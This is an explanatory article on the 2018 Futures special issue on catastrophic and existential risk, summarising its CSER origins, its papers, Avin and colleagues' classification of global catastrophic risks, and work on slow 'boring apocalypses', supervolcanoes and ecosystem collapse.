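# The 2018 Futures special issue on catastrophic and existential risk

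## Origins, editors and contents of the special issue

*Futures* is an academic journal of futures studies, the interdisciplinary study of how societies might develop over the long run and how people can prepare for it. In September 2018 its publisher, Elsevier, released volume 102, a special issue on global disasters, including human extinction, titled "Futures of Research in Catastrophic and Existential Risk". Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, edited the issue and wrote its introduction with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Both men worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre founded at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Its staff study dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and look for ways to reduce them. After the introduction come fourteen papers by contributors including ecologists, lawyers, philosophers, engineers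 and science advisers.

The issue grew out of the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which CSER held in 2016. Many of the papers began as talks there. According to CSER, a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the conference and some of the publications. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave a supplementary grant for the conference only.

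*Futures* had already published special issues on human extinction, edited by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor in 2009, and on confronting catastrophic threats, edited by Tonn and Seth Baum in 2015. In their *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) complained that scholars had written a good deal about the moral weight, probability and size of such threats, but much less about what to do about them. The 2015 papers therefore covered practical matters such as refuges for survivors, food production after the loss of agriculture, and ways to reduce the danger of nuclear winter. The 2018 issue kept some of this practical focus (David Denkenberger, who wrote on food and refuges in 2015, co-authored two of its papers), but its editors were more concerned with what the field had left out.

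### Definitions and difficulties

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh take their two main definitions from work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk is an especially severe global catastrophic risk that threatens to bring an early end to intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently destroy most of what it could become.

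An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover. A war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe by any standard, but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A collapse that left many people alive would still be existential if it permanently prevented further development. The editors do not quantify "serious harm", and contributors set their own thresholds.

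Humans have already survived at least one population bottleneck. Around 70,000 years ago, the total population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand people, possibly after a supervolcanic eruption, though researchers still dispute the timing, the scale and the volcano's role. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that this recovery is poor evidence about whether humans would survive a catastrophe today, because people now depend on one another across the whole planet and have technologies that no earlier generation had.

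The same novelty makes the subject hard to study. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because houses burn every day, but catastrophes on this scale are very rare or have never happened, so researchers have little data. Many of the dangers also come from human activity or new technology, which change while researchers are studying them. A forecast about a weapon or an industrial process can go out of date as engineers improve the technology and societies find other uses for it. For some risks, the editors write, researchers do not yet know what the danger consists of or how it would unfold, let alone how likely it is.

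### The editors' argument

By 2018 there was a small field of research on existential risk. The astronomer Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century?* in 2003, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and his colleagues did much of the founding work, opened in 2005. (The preprint of the introduction reads as if the institute also dated from 2003.) Similar organizations followed in the United States, Sweden, Japan and Germany. Governments had also begun to take notice. The 2014 annual report of Britain's chief scientific adviser had a chapter on existential risk, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on it in 2017.

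Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh complain that researchers in this field have mostly studied knock-out events, meaning single, sudden disasters, and their direct consequences. Their examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, physics experiments that go catastrophically wrong, and the development of artificial superintelligence. Several contributors think this focus is too narrow. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas describe "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly without a knock-out event, and Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza worry most about ecosystems whose collapse nobody knows how to predict.

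The editors also draw on palaeontology. They argue that even a mass extinction that seems to have been caused by one asteroid may have happened only because the living communities it struck had already lost some of their resilience. If the same is true of human societies, researchers need to list possible shocks and also study how shocks and slower stresses affect the stability of whole systems. They also need to take smaller hazards seriously, because a weakened system might fail under a shock that a healthy one would absorb.

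This is plausible but has little support. The extinction study that the editors cite covers one continent at the end of the Cretaceous, and it is better evidence that earlier changes contributed to the asteroid's effects than that they were necessary for them. The editors also do not measure how much of the literature is about knock-out events. They conclude only that slow and cascading causes "may" be understudied because they are difficult to work on.

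The field needs people from many disciplines, because a cascade can pass from a crop failure to a trade dispute to a war, and no single discipline can trace it. It also needs methods suited to questions without data. The editors suggest borrowing them from technological forecasting and urban planning, where researchers already use structured expert surveys and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change). Finally, the field needs to work more closely with policymakers, technology leaders and the public, because even correct analysis can't prevent a catastrophe unless people act on it.

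Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think a healthy field can study slow processes, small hazards and the quality of government institutions while still studying asteroids and supervolcanoes. Attention to different kinds of risk, they write, "needn't be a zero-sum game". Grants and staff are limited, however, so work on one kind of risk can still leave less for another. They acknowledge that such a broad scope also makes it hard to say where research on existential risk stops. They therefore treat existential risk partly as a perspective from which people could assess any new technology or institution, as well as a list of topics.

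### The fourteen papers

CSER's announcement speaks of fifteen papers, a count that includes the introduction, and sorts the rest into four groups.

- Global catastrophic risks broadly: Liu, Lauta and Maas, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*; Shahar Avin and colleagues, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*; Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*.
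- Specific risks and interventions: Kareiva and Carranza, *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*; Denkenberger and Robert Blair, *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*; John Halstead, *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, on a proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles; Currie, *Geoengineering tensions*; Donghyun Kim and Seul-Ki Song, *Measuring changes in urban functional capacity for climate resilience*.
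- Technology, ethics and governance: Jo Husbands, *The challenge of framing*, on how to engage life scientists over research that somebody could misuse; Christine Aicardi and colleagues, *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*.
- Law, policy, governance: Crowley, Shang and Dando (2018), *Preserving the norm against chemical weapons*; Binder (2018), *The findings of an empirical study of the application of criminal law* in disasters; Claire Craig, *Risk management in a policy environment*; Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*.

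The papers are grouped loosely. Currie's paper on geoengineering is largely about how to govern science, and the Korean study of cities is grouped with work on supervolcanoes although it is not about a global catastrophe.

### Science, law and government

That Korean study is an example of the borrowing the editors recommend. Kim and Song measured how well cities can cope with a changing climate while their populations age and shrink. They divided city functions into four types (basic, developmental, sustainable and maintenance), measured these with 25 indicators, and grouped 232 Korean cities by the results for 2000, 2005 and 2010. The groupings for 2000 and 2005 were similar but those for 2010 were different, so Kim and Song called for data covering a longer period. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh value the paper mainly for its use of the Delphi technique, in which researchers question a panel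 of experts in rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The technique suits problems on which experts have judgement but few measurements, as is true of most global catastrophic risks.

Craig, too, starts from ordinary risks. Her essay draws on some fifteen years of practice in British central government and uses examples such as the official response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. She argues that ministers will first see an extreme risk through their experience of familiar ones, so advisers should tie each assessment to the decision it serves and keep the discussion from narrowing to one discipline. She also points out that politicians fear having failed to act when they should have, while scientists fear reporting a finding that later proves wrong. An adviser who waits for robust evidence of an unprecedented danger may therefore be following good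 scientific practice but be of little use to a minister.

Husbands (called "Husband" in places in the preprint of the introduction) asks how to get life scientists to take seriously the possibility of dual-use research, which is work with a legitimate purpose that somebody could also turn to harm. Her central contrast goes back to *Responsibilities or Requirements* (2014). Security officials and diplomats tend to begin with what the law says a scientist "must" do, but one can instead begin with what a scientist "should" do as a matter of professional conduct. Husbands favours the second, particularly for a first approach, because it makes scientists part of the solution. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare it with plagiarism, which scientists avoid as part of doing their job properly. Her evidence consists of illustrations from the outreach of international scientific organisations and from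 a controversy over research on avian influenza. These are better evidence that the approach is workable than that it changes how scientists behave.

Professional norms have less hold on governments, for which treaties matter more. Michael Crowley, Lijun Shang and Malcolm Dando are concerned that states could misuse advances in neuroscience to develop chemical weapons that act on the brain, including agents that their makers would describe as merely incapacitating. The Chemical Weapons Convention embodies the norm against using chemical weapons. Crowley and colleagues see two threats to that norm, the use of such weapons and scientific progress that makes new ones possible. States review the convention only every five years, and science advances faster than that. Their modest remedy was a multi-author book, to be published by the Royal Society of Chemistry before the 2018 review conference,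 to inform delegates about the scientific issues.

Denis Binder counted criminal prosecutions over disasters and tragedies other than terrorism, and found 48 before 2000 and 152 between then and September 2016. Over 60% of the later cases were in Asia and the Pacific islands, led by India and China. Most of the cases involved structural failures or accidents at sea, and many of the defendants were government officials. Some of the rise may reflect how much easier it is to find recent cases, although Binder, in *Criminal Law—The Increasing Application of Criminal Law in Disasters and Tragedies*, describes the same trend as global and as extending to a wide range of statutory crimes. The editors see the figures as a sign that people increasingly treat disasters as somebody's fault. It is doubtful that the threat of prosecution could do much to prevent an existential catastrophe, since courts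 might not survive one.

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan ask how a parliament might act before a catastrophe on behalf of future people, who cannot vote. They define a global catastrophe more precisely than the editors do, as an event or process that kills roughly a tenth of the world's population or does comparable damage. They argue that governments neglect such risks partly because elections reward short-term results and partly because a country that pays to reduce a global risk gets only a fraction of the benefit.

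Jones and colleagues compared institutions for future generations in six countries and found that the strongest did not last. Israel's commissioner, who could in effect block legislation, started work in 2001 and was not replaced after a single five-year term. Members of parliament had complained of interference as well as cost. Hungary's commissioner handled more than 200 substantive legal cases a year from 2008, until a new government merged the office with others and cut its powers. Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993. Its 17 members of parliament, drawn from all parties, have almost no formal power, yet the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses to official reports on the future. Jones and colleagues draw what they admit is an uncomfortable lesson, that politicians may not tolerate an institution strong enough to protect future people. Six cases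 are too few to settle the matter, and the successes in Singapore and Finland owe something to a local habit of long-term planning. The comparison still persuaded them to recommend small steps for Britain, beginning with an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body through which members of different parties pursue a shared interest.

That recommendation was carried out before the special issue was complete. Cambridge students, including Jones, set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, and it launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018. The Labour MP Daniel Zeichner became chair, and seventeen other MPs and peers, including Rees, joined him (CSER 2018). By January 2021 the group had about 100 members. In *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, Founders Pledge credits the group with helping Rees win a House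 of Lords committee on risk planning, and with work on risk management that preceded a government promise to review how it assesses risks.

Sam, who had run the group's secretariat from 2019 to 2021, reviewed these results in December 2025 and found less change than hoped. The government had become noticeably better at assessing risks and somewhat more accountable for them, but a plan for a future generations commissioner in Scotland had made minimal progress. This lukewarm verdict is more credible because Sam was partly judging Sam's own work. The group had also collapsed in the meantime. Its secretariat had shrunk to one person, who had to stop work in early 2024, and the group lost its registration that March because it couldn't afford a replacement. Jones and colleagues had worried about a different threat, that politicians would abolish institutions that grew too powerful. The group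 registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

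## How Avin and colleagues classify global catastrophic risks

By 2018 researchers had produced several lists of possible global catastrophes. They usually took one event at a time, which tended to fall within a single discipline, and traced how it might kill an enormous number of people. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues call this work fruitful but complain that nobody had a method for combining it into a comprehensive view. The six authors, who included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and the conservation biologist William Sutherland, all worked at CSER.

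Avin and colleagues concede that a complete list of global catastrophic risks may be impossible. An impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres across, or an eruption that throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock, could have happened at any time since humans evolved. Natural pandemics and ecosystem collapse became more likely as the population grew and used more resources. New technologies have since added the risks of nuclear winter and engineered viruses.

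According to Avin and colleagues, every global catastrophe involves at least one critical system that breaks down, at least one mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and at least one failure by people to prevent or limit it. Researchers can study these components separately and then look for combinations that nobody has considered.

### Critical systems

A system or process is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange critical systems in seven groups. Physical systems are at the bottom, followed by biogeochemical ones, such as the cycles that move carbon and water through air, sea, rock and living things. The cellular, anatomical and whole-organism groups come next, then ecological systems, and finally sociotechnological ones such as food supply and health care.

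The order of the systems reflects how they depend on one another. People cannot survive unless their organs work, and organs cannot work unless their cells do. Damage to a low-level system therefore threatens life directly. Food and health systems instead keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. Humans lived without modern hospitals or power grids for most of their history, but eight billion people could not easily do so now. A long loss of water or electricity could also cause social unrest, which might do more harm than the original failure.

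Much of this comes from research on planetary boundaries. In 2009 the environmental scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed limits to environmental change within which humanity could operate safely. Avin and colleagues include many of the processes Rockström's team studied in their biogeochemical group, and extend the idea of safe limits to human bodies and societies. Their definition uses the phrase "beyond some limit" without giving numbers, but they hope that specialists will eventually work out safe bounds for each system.

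The systems also overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, affects the stability of ecosystems but is hard to separate from the carbon, sulphur and water cycles. Avin and colleagues suggest that historians and archaeologists could help trace such connections by studying smaller collapses. They cite Easter Island, where they say people cut down too many palms to make canoes, degraded the island's ecology and so lost their food supply. Archaeologists dispute that account, so it is a weak example of the method.

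### How damage spreads

A local failure, such as a crop failure in one region, can threaten most of humanity only if something spreads it around the world. Avin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of global spread mechanism.

Some of the mechanisms that spread harm around the world are natural processes that already operate on a global scale, such as winds and ocean currents. This group also includes a very large asteroid, because its effects are global from the start. Other mechanisms are networks that people have built, including air travel and digital communications. The rest are replicators, which copy themselves or get people to copy them. A replicator may be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like a viral video or an ideology that urges its followers to recruit others.

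The worst cases often combine mechanisms. In an ocean current, a virus that infects several species of fish would spread much faster than toxins, which cannot reproduce, and a human disease can travel by air with its hosts. A computer worm could spread as fast as digital networks carry data, shutting down hospitals, mines and power plants. Information can also contribute less directly. As biological instructions and equipment become widely available, an amateur could make and release a pathogen that once only a large laboratory could have produced.

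### How people fail

The third dimension covers prevention and mitigation failures, which Avin and colleagues sort into four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond institutional. Short-term thinking can affect one person's judgement or a whole organisation's. At the highest level, political conflicts and disagreements about justice can stop countries from sharing the cost of a remedy.

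Avin and colleagues model this part of their classification on the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, an agreement on managing disasters that 187 United Nations member states adopted in 2015. The framework covers the human side of disasters in detail, but it was written with natural hazards in mind. Avin and colleagues think human-made risks are far more likely to cause a severe global catastrophe, and they point out that recovery and compensation are of little use against a threat that leaves no time to react and no second chance.

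Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident to show how human and institutional failures compound one another. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved between jobs in the industry and at its regulator. Groupthink made matters worse. An analysis limited to the reactor and the tsunami would have missed these failures.

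### An asteroid and an escaped virus

Avin and colleagues' simplest example is a large asteroid impact. The mitigation failure is that people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. The impact raises a cloud of dust, which natural circulation spreads around the planet. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the critical system, the global food system, fails in a way that people cannot overcome. Dividing the scenario into these parts suggests where people might intervene. Nobody knows how to clear the dust from the sky, but people could develop a way to deflect the asteroid or prepare to produce food without sunlight.

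A pandemic that begins with a laboratory escape is a better test because human error plays a larger part in it. The disease attacks the human body, so anatomical systems are among those at risk. The pathogen is a biological replicator and can spread through transport networks, air and water. All of this is true of any pandemic, but a laboratory escape differs in how people let it happen. A technician may lack skill or misjudge the danger, the laboratory may have too few staff or reward the wrong behaviour, and no outside body may monitor it or enforce the rules.

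A pandemic might start in farm animals because a government spent too little on veterinary surveillance. It could affect the same systems and spread in the same ways as a pandemic that started in a laboratory, but better laboratory inspections would not prevent it. Avin and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a policymaker needs all three dimensions of their classification: the systems affected, how the harm spreads, and why prevention fails.

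### The grid and its main lesson

Avin and colleagues combine their categories in a grid, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other. They place eight hypothetical scenarios on it: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence, and the sudden warming that could follow if a geoengineering scheme stopped. Each scenario's letter appears in every square where the scenario would probably undermine that system through that mechanism. The colour of a square shows how many scenarios fall there, from grey for none to red for three or more.

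The main lesson is that disasters with very different causes can do their worst damage in the same way. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all reduce sunlight, ruin harvests and cause mass starvation. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of the three, whereas asteroid deflection would do nothing for people in a volcanic winter. Avin and colleagues take this remedy from a 2015 book by Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce. They still see a case for asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament, but conclude that alternative foods may deserve more attention than people had thought.

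A second version of the grid lists remedies, including food production without photosynthesis, asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament, more resilient digital systems, restrictions on the spread of risky technologies, and limits on human contact during a pandemic. Avin and colleagues also recommended research into how society would function under such limits, about two years before governments imposed them against COVID-19.

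Florian Jehn, reviewing lists of catastrophes in *What could go wrong?* (2025), also reads the classification as evidence that the food system is especially vulnerable. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, gives the idea of shared remedies some independent support. Self-sufficiency, especially in food, was among the most common advantages. But many advantages conflicted with one another, and even Australia, which showed resilience to the widest range of disasters, would still need international trade and cooperation. The grid of remedies cannot record such conflicts because it marks where a measure would help but not where it would do harm.

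Avin and colleagues propose two further uses for the classification. It could serve as an index of expertise, so that a government facing an unfamiliar danger could quickly see which disciplines it needed. Researchers could also work through unusual combinations of system and mechanism to look for dangers that nobody has thought of. Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search would not guarantee against surprises. Empty squares are also hard to interpret because the grid has only eight scenarios on it. An empty square may mean that the combination is safe or only that none of the eight scenarios involves it.

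### What the grid leaves out

Neither version of the grid contains probabilities or costs, so an asteroid impact counts for as much as a nuclear war, although the two may differ greatly in likelihood. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), found the chance of human extinction from threats outside human control to be extremely low, and the chance from human-made threats far more uncertain. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy that helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost matter as well. They claim only that the overlap may justify a fuller analysis across risks. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves others to estimate those three factors, which is the hardest part of setting priorities.

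Avin and colleagues left the human failures off the grid. They explain that this dimension divides each scenario into many finer ones, as the two pandemics show, and that a table of them would be difficult to produce, so they deferred it to later work. The omission is serious for a paper about prevention, because the printed grid cannot distinguish between pandemics that call for different policies.

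The grid also doesn't show the order in which systems break down. A mark on it records only that a scenario threatens a system through a certain mechanism. The asteroid example depends on a sequence, from dust to darkness to hunger, which Avin and colleagues have to explain in words.

Avin and colleagues relied on their own judgement to classify the scenarios. They chose ones that were familiar, plausible and varied, and they describe the selection as far from comprehensive. To improve on it, they proposed that experts on each system, mechanism and type of failure write short summaries of the evidence. Editors would collect these in a central repository, similar to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and update the classification as knowledge advanced.

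CSER researchers did build a related tool, TERRA, which gathers publications on existential risk. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe it as a semi-automated tool for reviewing literature. It is a bibliography and does not replace the expert summaries. The anthology also reprinted the 2018 paper, with a note from Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) that the text predated COVID-19 and had not been updated, so the classification they had called "dynamic" had not changed in six years.

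### Classifying risks by when people can stop them

The most direct alternative came two years after the special issue. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), considered only risks of extinction and sorted them by the stages at which people could intervene. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. Each risk receives one label for how it gets past each of these defences, as in four of their examples:

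| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural: no human cause | Large: global before anyone can respond | Habitat: the environment can no longer support people |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious: a small group intends harm | Cascading: damage grows in many steps | Vector: people carry it everywhere |
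| A false alarm triggers nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident: a small group causes a harm that people had foreseen but not intended | Leverage: a few steps multiply the damage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict: large groups harm each other deliberately | Leverage | Capability: survivors lose an ability they need in the long run |

This method can separate the two nuclear wars. Better warning systems might prevent the one that starts with a false alarm, while the other calls for diplomacy long before anyone launches a missile. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues counted 45 critical systems in the earlier classification and avoided sorting risks by system. They argue that natural and engineered pandemics could damage the same systems and spread in the same way but still need different policies.

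Avin and colleagues also express their scheme as a formula. If *c* is the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction, the probability of extinction is *p = c × g × e*. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 2%, then *p* is one in a thousand. Halving any of the three figures halves *p*, so cutting *e* by one percentage point would halve it, while cutting *c* by one point would reduce it by only a tenth.

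Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people should look for the probability they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so money should go to deflection and food security. Because the easiest improvements in any layer eventually run out, a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers.

This approach is more useful than the grid for deciding how to reduce a particular risk. But it depends on probabilities that researchers often cannot estimate, and it does not show a government how to divide money between different risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they also ignore interactions between the defences. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the disease but delay research on a treatment. They regard the two classifications as complementary, and think the long catalogue of critical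 systems can help identify weak points shared by many risks. They also credit Avin and colleagues with addressing why sensible policies so often go unimplemented, which their own scheme does not cover.

### Later use

The clearest application of the 2018 classification is to climate change. In 2021, SJ Beard and colleagues, including Avin, described "global system death spirals", feedback loops in which reversing or adapting to the damage takes more effort than a weakened society can manage (cited in Sundaram and Mani, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In their main example, damage to ecosystems reduces food supplies, hunger contributes to conflict, and conflict damages ecosystems further because governments stop protecting nature.

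Beard and colleagues used the list of critical systems to argue that earlier studies had concentrated on temperature, sea level and heat stress and had neglected food and politics. They then used the spread mechanisms to explain why the damage might be hard to contain. The classification helped them describe a plausible scenario, but they did not estimate how likely it was. They also warned readers not to treat the grid's placement of ecosystem collapse as a rigorous analysis, because the grid's purpose had been largely conceptual. Since one of them had helped create the classification, that warning deserves to be taken seriously for the other seven scenarios too.

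Other later studies share the paper's general approach more than its grid. Sundaram and Mani name Russell Blong's 2021 analysis, which follows the physical, economic and cultural effects of four routes to catastrophe (sea level rise, a large eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm). Their own review, written for the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council, reproduces the paper's diagrams of critical systems and human failures. According to the anthology, the paper gave much of CSER's research its conceptual framework. Sundaram and Mani also work at CSER, so these examples are better evidence of influence within the centre than of wide adoption outside it.

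## Slow collapse, and the papers on volcanoes, ecosystems and geoengineering

Avin and colleagues broke catastrophes into their parts, but they worked from familiar catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) ask whether a catastrophe needs a spectacular cause. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes people should avoid, but think researchers have studied too few of the ways those outcomes could come about. In their boring apocalypses, weaknesses and minor shocks make one another worse until civilisation fails.

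### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues write from the perspective of law and policy, and they borrow their main tool from disaster studies:

*Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is what brings the two into contact. For example, a major earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only if it could bring down the local buildings or institutions (their vulnerability) and if these are in an earthquake zone (their exposure). Neither a city nor a country can prevent the earthquake, but a city can reduce its risk by strengthening its buildings, and a country can do so by building elsewhere.

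The formula is an aid to thinking about risk. Liu and colleagues say in a note that it is not a mathematically valid equation, and they give no units for its factors. Taken literally, it would also contradict their claim that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, are so large that stronger institutions would make almost no difference. In a true product, halving the vulnerability halves the risk, whatever the hazard.

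They divide vulnerabilities into four kinds, three of which they match to legal concepts.

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. People need food, water, air and light almost without interruption, so a long volcanic winter could kill them.
- Passive vulnerabilities result from omission. Engineers have the technology for an asteroid defence programme, for example, but governments have not deployed one.
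- Active vulnerabilities result from negligence, when people act without enough care. Farmers around the world have come to rely on the same few staple crops, which one engineered disease could destroy.
- Intentional vulnerabilities are ones that somebody knowingly maintains. Under a "launch-on-warning" policy, a nuclear power is ready to fire its missiles as soon as its warning systems report an attack. These systems can fail, but governments accept some danger of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence.

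Law and policy can do more about the later kinds than the first, since no legislature can repeal the need to eat. Liu and colleagues also split passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones:

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No warning system for supervolcanic eruptions | Security flaws in computer chips that people use all over the world |
| Institutional | Too little public money for foods that could feed people in a volcanic winter | Perverse incentives that stop officials from coordinating on known risks |
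| Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios as film plots | Distrust of the authorities, which hampers the response to a disaster |

Liu and colleagues divide exposure into parallel kinds. Ontological exposure comes from living on Earth, within reach of asteroids and supervolcanoes. Indirect and direct exposure are side effects of arrangements people made for other purposes, and either can affect society or the natural environment on which it depends. Overfishing is an example of indirect exposure, and deforestation is an example of direct exposure. Intentional exposure includes keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A smaller-scale example is the United States government's decision to spend billions rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues use this example, without condemning the decision, to show that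 people often have reasons, such as history and identity, for choosing exposure over safety.

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply, so two researchers could easily classify the same danger differently. Deforestation counts as more direct than overfishing for no obvious reason, and nuclear weapons appear as a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. The scheme works better as a checklist than as a classification, because it could prompt somebody who has thought only about preventing nuclear war to ask about launch procedures or public trust.

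### Why a small shock might be enough

Liu and colleagues call a danger an existential hazard if it could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. They argue that such a catastrophe can also happen without an existential hazard. As the editors also argue, a weakened society might fail under a shock that a robust one would survive. Something must still trigger the collapse, but it could be a series of minor events that pass unnoticed. In that case, the vulnerability or exposure is existential even though the hazard is ordinary.

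If this is right, removing hazards one by one may give people a false sense of security. Liu and colleagues write that preventing a nuclear war or defeating a global pandemic would be a historic achievement, but a hollow one if humanity succumbed to social strife or ecosystem collapse a few decades later. They also worry that politicians who lack the will for harder reforms could adopt a technical remedy that looks simple, such as greater capacity to produce vaccines, then announce that they had dealt with the danger and do nothing more. The fear is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues give no example of a government that has done this with a global catastrophic risk.

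Their evidence that small shocks can be enough to cause collapse comes from histories of past societies. Jared Diamond says that collapse can be slow and have many interacting causes. Niall Ferguson thinks that civilisations can seem stable for a long time until a slight disturbance tips them into crisis. Ronald Wright argues that societies become highly vulnerable to natural fluctuations once they demand all that their land can provide. These accounts differ about speed, but they are compatible if weaknesses accumulate slowly and the final fall is quick.

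But all of these histories concern single societies. When one collapsed, people elsewhere carried on, and none of the collapses permanently ended human development. Liu and colleagues respond that once-separate civilisations have merged, so causes that used to destroy one society might now destroy all of them. That may be true, but the same connections allow an undamaged region to send food and expertise to a damaged one, and we can't tell from the histories which effect would be larger today. The histories are good evidence that a small shock can topple a fragile society, but much weaker evidence that the result could be existential.

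Liu and colleagues suggest that vulnerability calls for adaptation as well as prevention. A government can adapt before a disaster as well as after it, for example by diversifying its crops or reforming its institutions without knowing which hazard will come. Such measures might be worthwhile even if no catastrophe followed.

Liu and colleagues concede that this approach has drawbacks. Attempts to reduce vulnerability can create new and possibly worse risks, which they compare with illnesses that doctors cause. Governments would also bring their existing political and institutional problems to the task. And a theory in which almost any weakness could contribute to the end of civilisation makes it harder to decide how to respond. They leave open whether the gain in realism is worth the extra complexity. A government that took their advice would need some way to decide which of a very long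 list of vulnerabilities to address first.

### Volcanoes and ecosystems

Four other papers in the issue examine hazards, vulnerabilities and attempted remedies in more detail, although the editors do not group them this way. In *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions*, Denkenberger and Blair look for ways to reduce the hazard itself, an eruption that throws out a trillion tonnes of material. They list 64 possible interventions, while earlier researchers had proposed only five.

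Some of the interventions would prevent or delay an eruption by changing the properties of the magma, releasing some of it, strengthening the rock above it or adding weight on top. Others would provoke a less intense eruption, stop one that had begun, contain the erupted material or break up the plume. Denkenberger and Blair assessed the feasibility and risk of 38 of these interventions, but only qualitatively. They thought the most promising were building dams to hold water above the magma chamber and piling soil on top of it. They estimated that one year of effort on dams or fifteen years on soil could delay an eruption by a century on average.

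These figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, so work estimated at fifteen years could take anywhere from 1.5 to 150. Denkenberger and Blair left cost estimates to later work. Nobody has tested these methods at anything near the necessary scale, and delaying an eruption might make it more intense. The public would also have to accept large engineering works on top of a dangerous volcano. Denkenberger and Blair therefore recommend comparing the cost-effectiveness of their proposals with that of preparing to live through an eruption. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this compares reducing a hazard with reducing a vulnerability.

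In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza worry about hazards that people may not recognise in time, so no comparable engineering project could remove them. They argue that the greatest environmental danger is ignorance of how environmental stresses feed back on themselves and amplify one another. To find where this could be catastrophic, they reviewed the planetary boundaries proposed by Rockström and his colleagues.

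They judge six of the boundaries unlikely to involve existential risk: those for nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity, land use, chemical pollution and aerosols in the air. Damage from excess nitrogen and phosphorus is mostly local, as in the dead zones that fertiliser has caused in the Gulf of Mexico. Pollution kills people, but it does so quickly and visibly enough for governments to act. After the London fog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, for example, Britain soon brought in controls. (Ozone depletion falls outside the six, but countries are already reversing it under the Montreal Protocol.)

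Kareiva and Carranza's most contentious judgement is about biodiversity. Experiments show that ecosystems work less well when they lose species, but these experiments are small, and in many places the number of local species has stayed about the same because newcomers have replaced those that disappeared. They think the world could plausibly lose half its species, which they regard as a tragedy, but they cannot identify how this would end civilisation. They acknowledge that many conservation scientists would be uncomfortable with this conclusion.

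Climate change, disruption of the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification are the three boundaries that Kareiva and Carranza consider existential. All three affect supplies of food and water, and shortages can lead to conflict. The harm also comes long after the cause, so people feel little urgency. In a survey they cite, about 70% of Americans believed that the world was warming, but only 40% expected it to harm them. Warming can also reinforce itself by melting snow and ice that would have reflected sunlight, and by speeding up the decay of organic matter, which releases more carbon dioxide.

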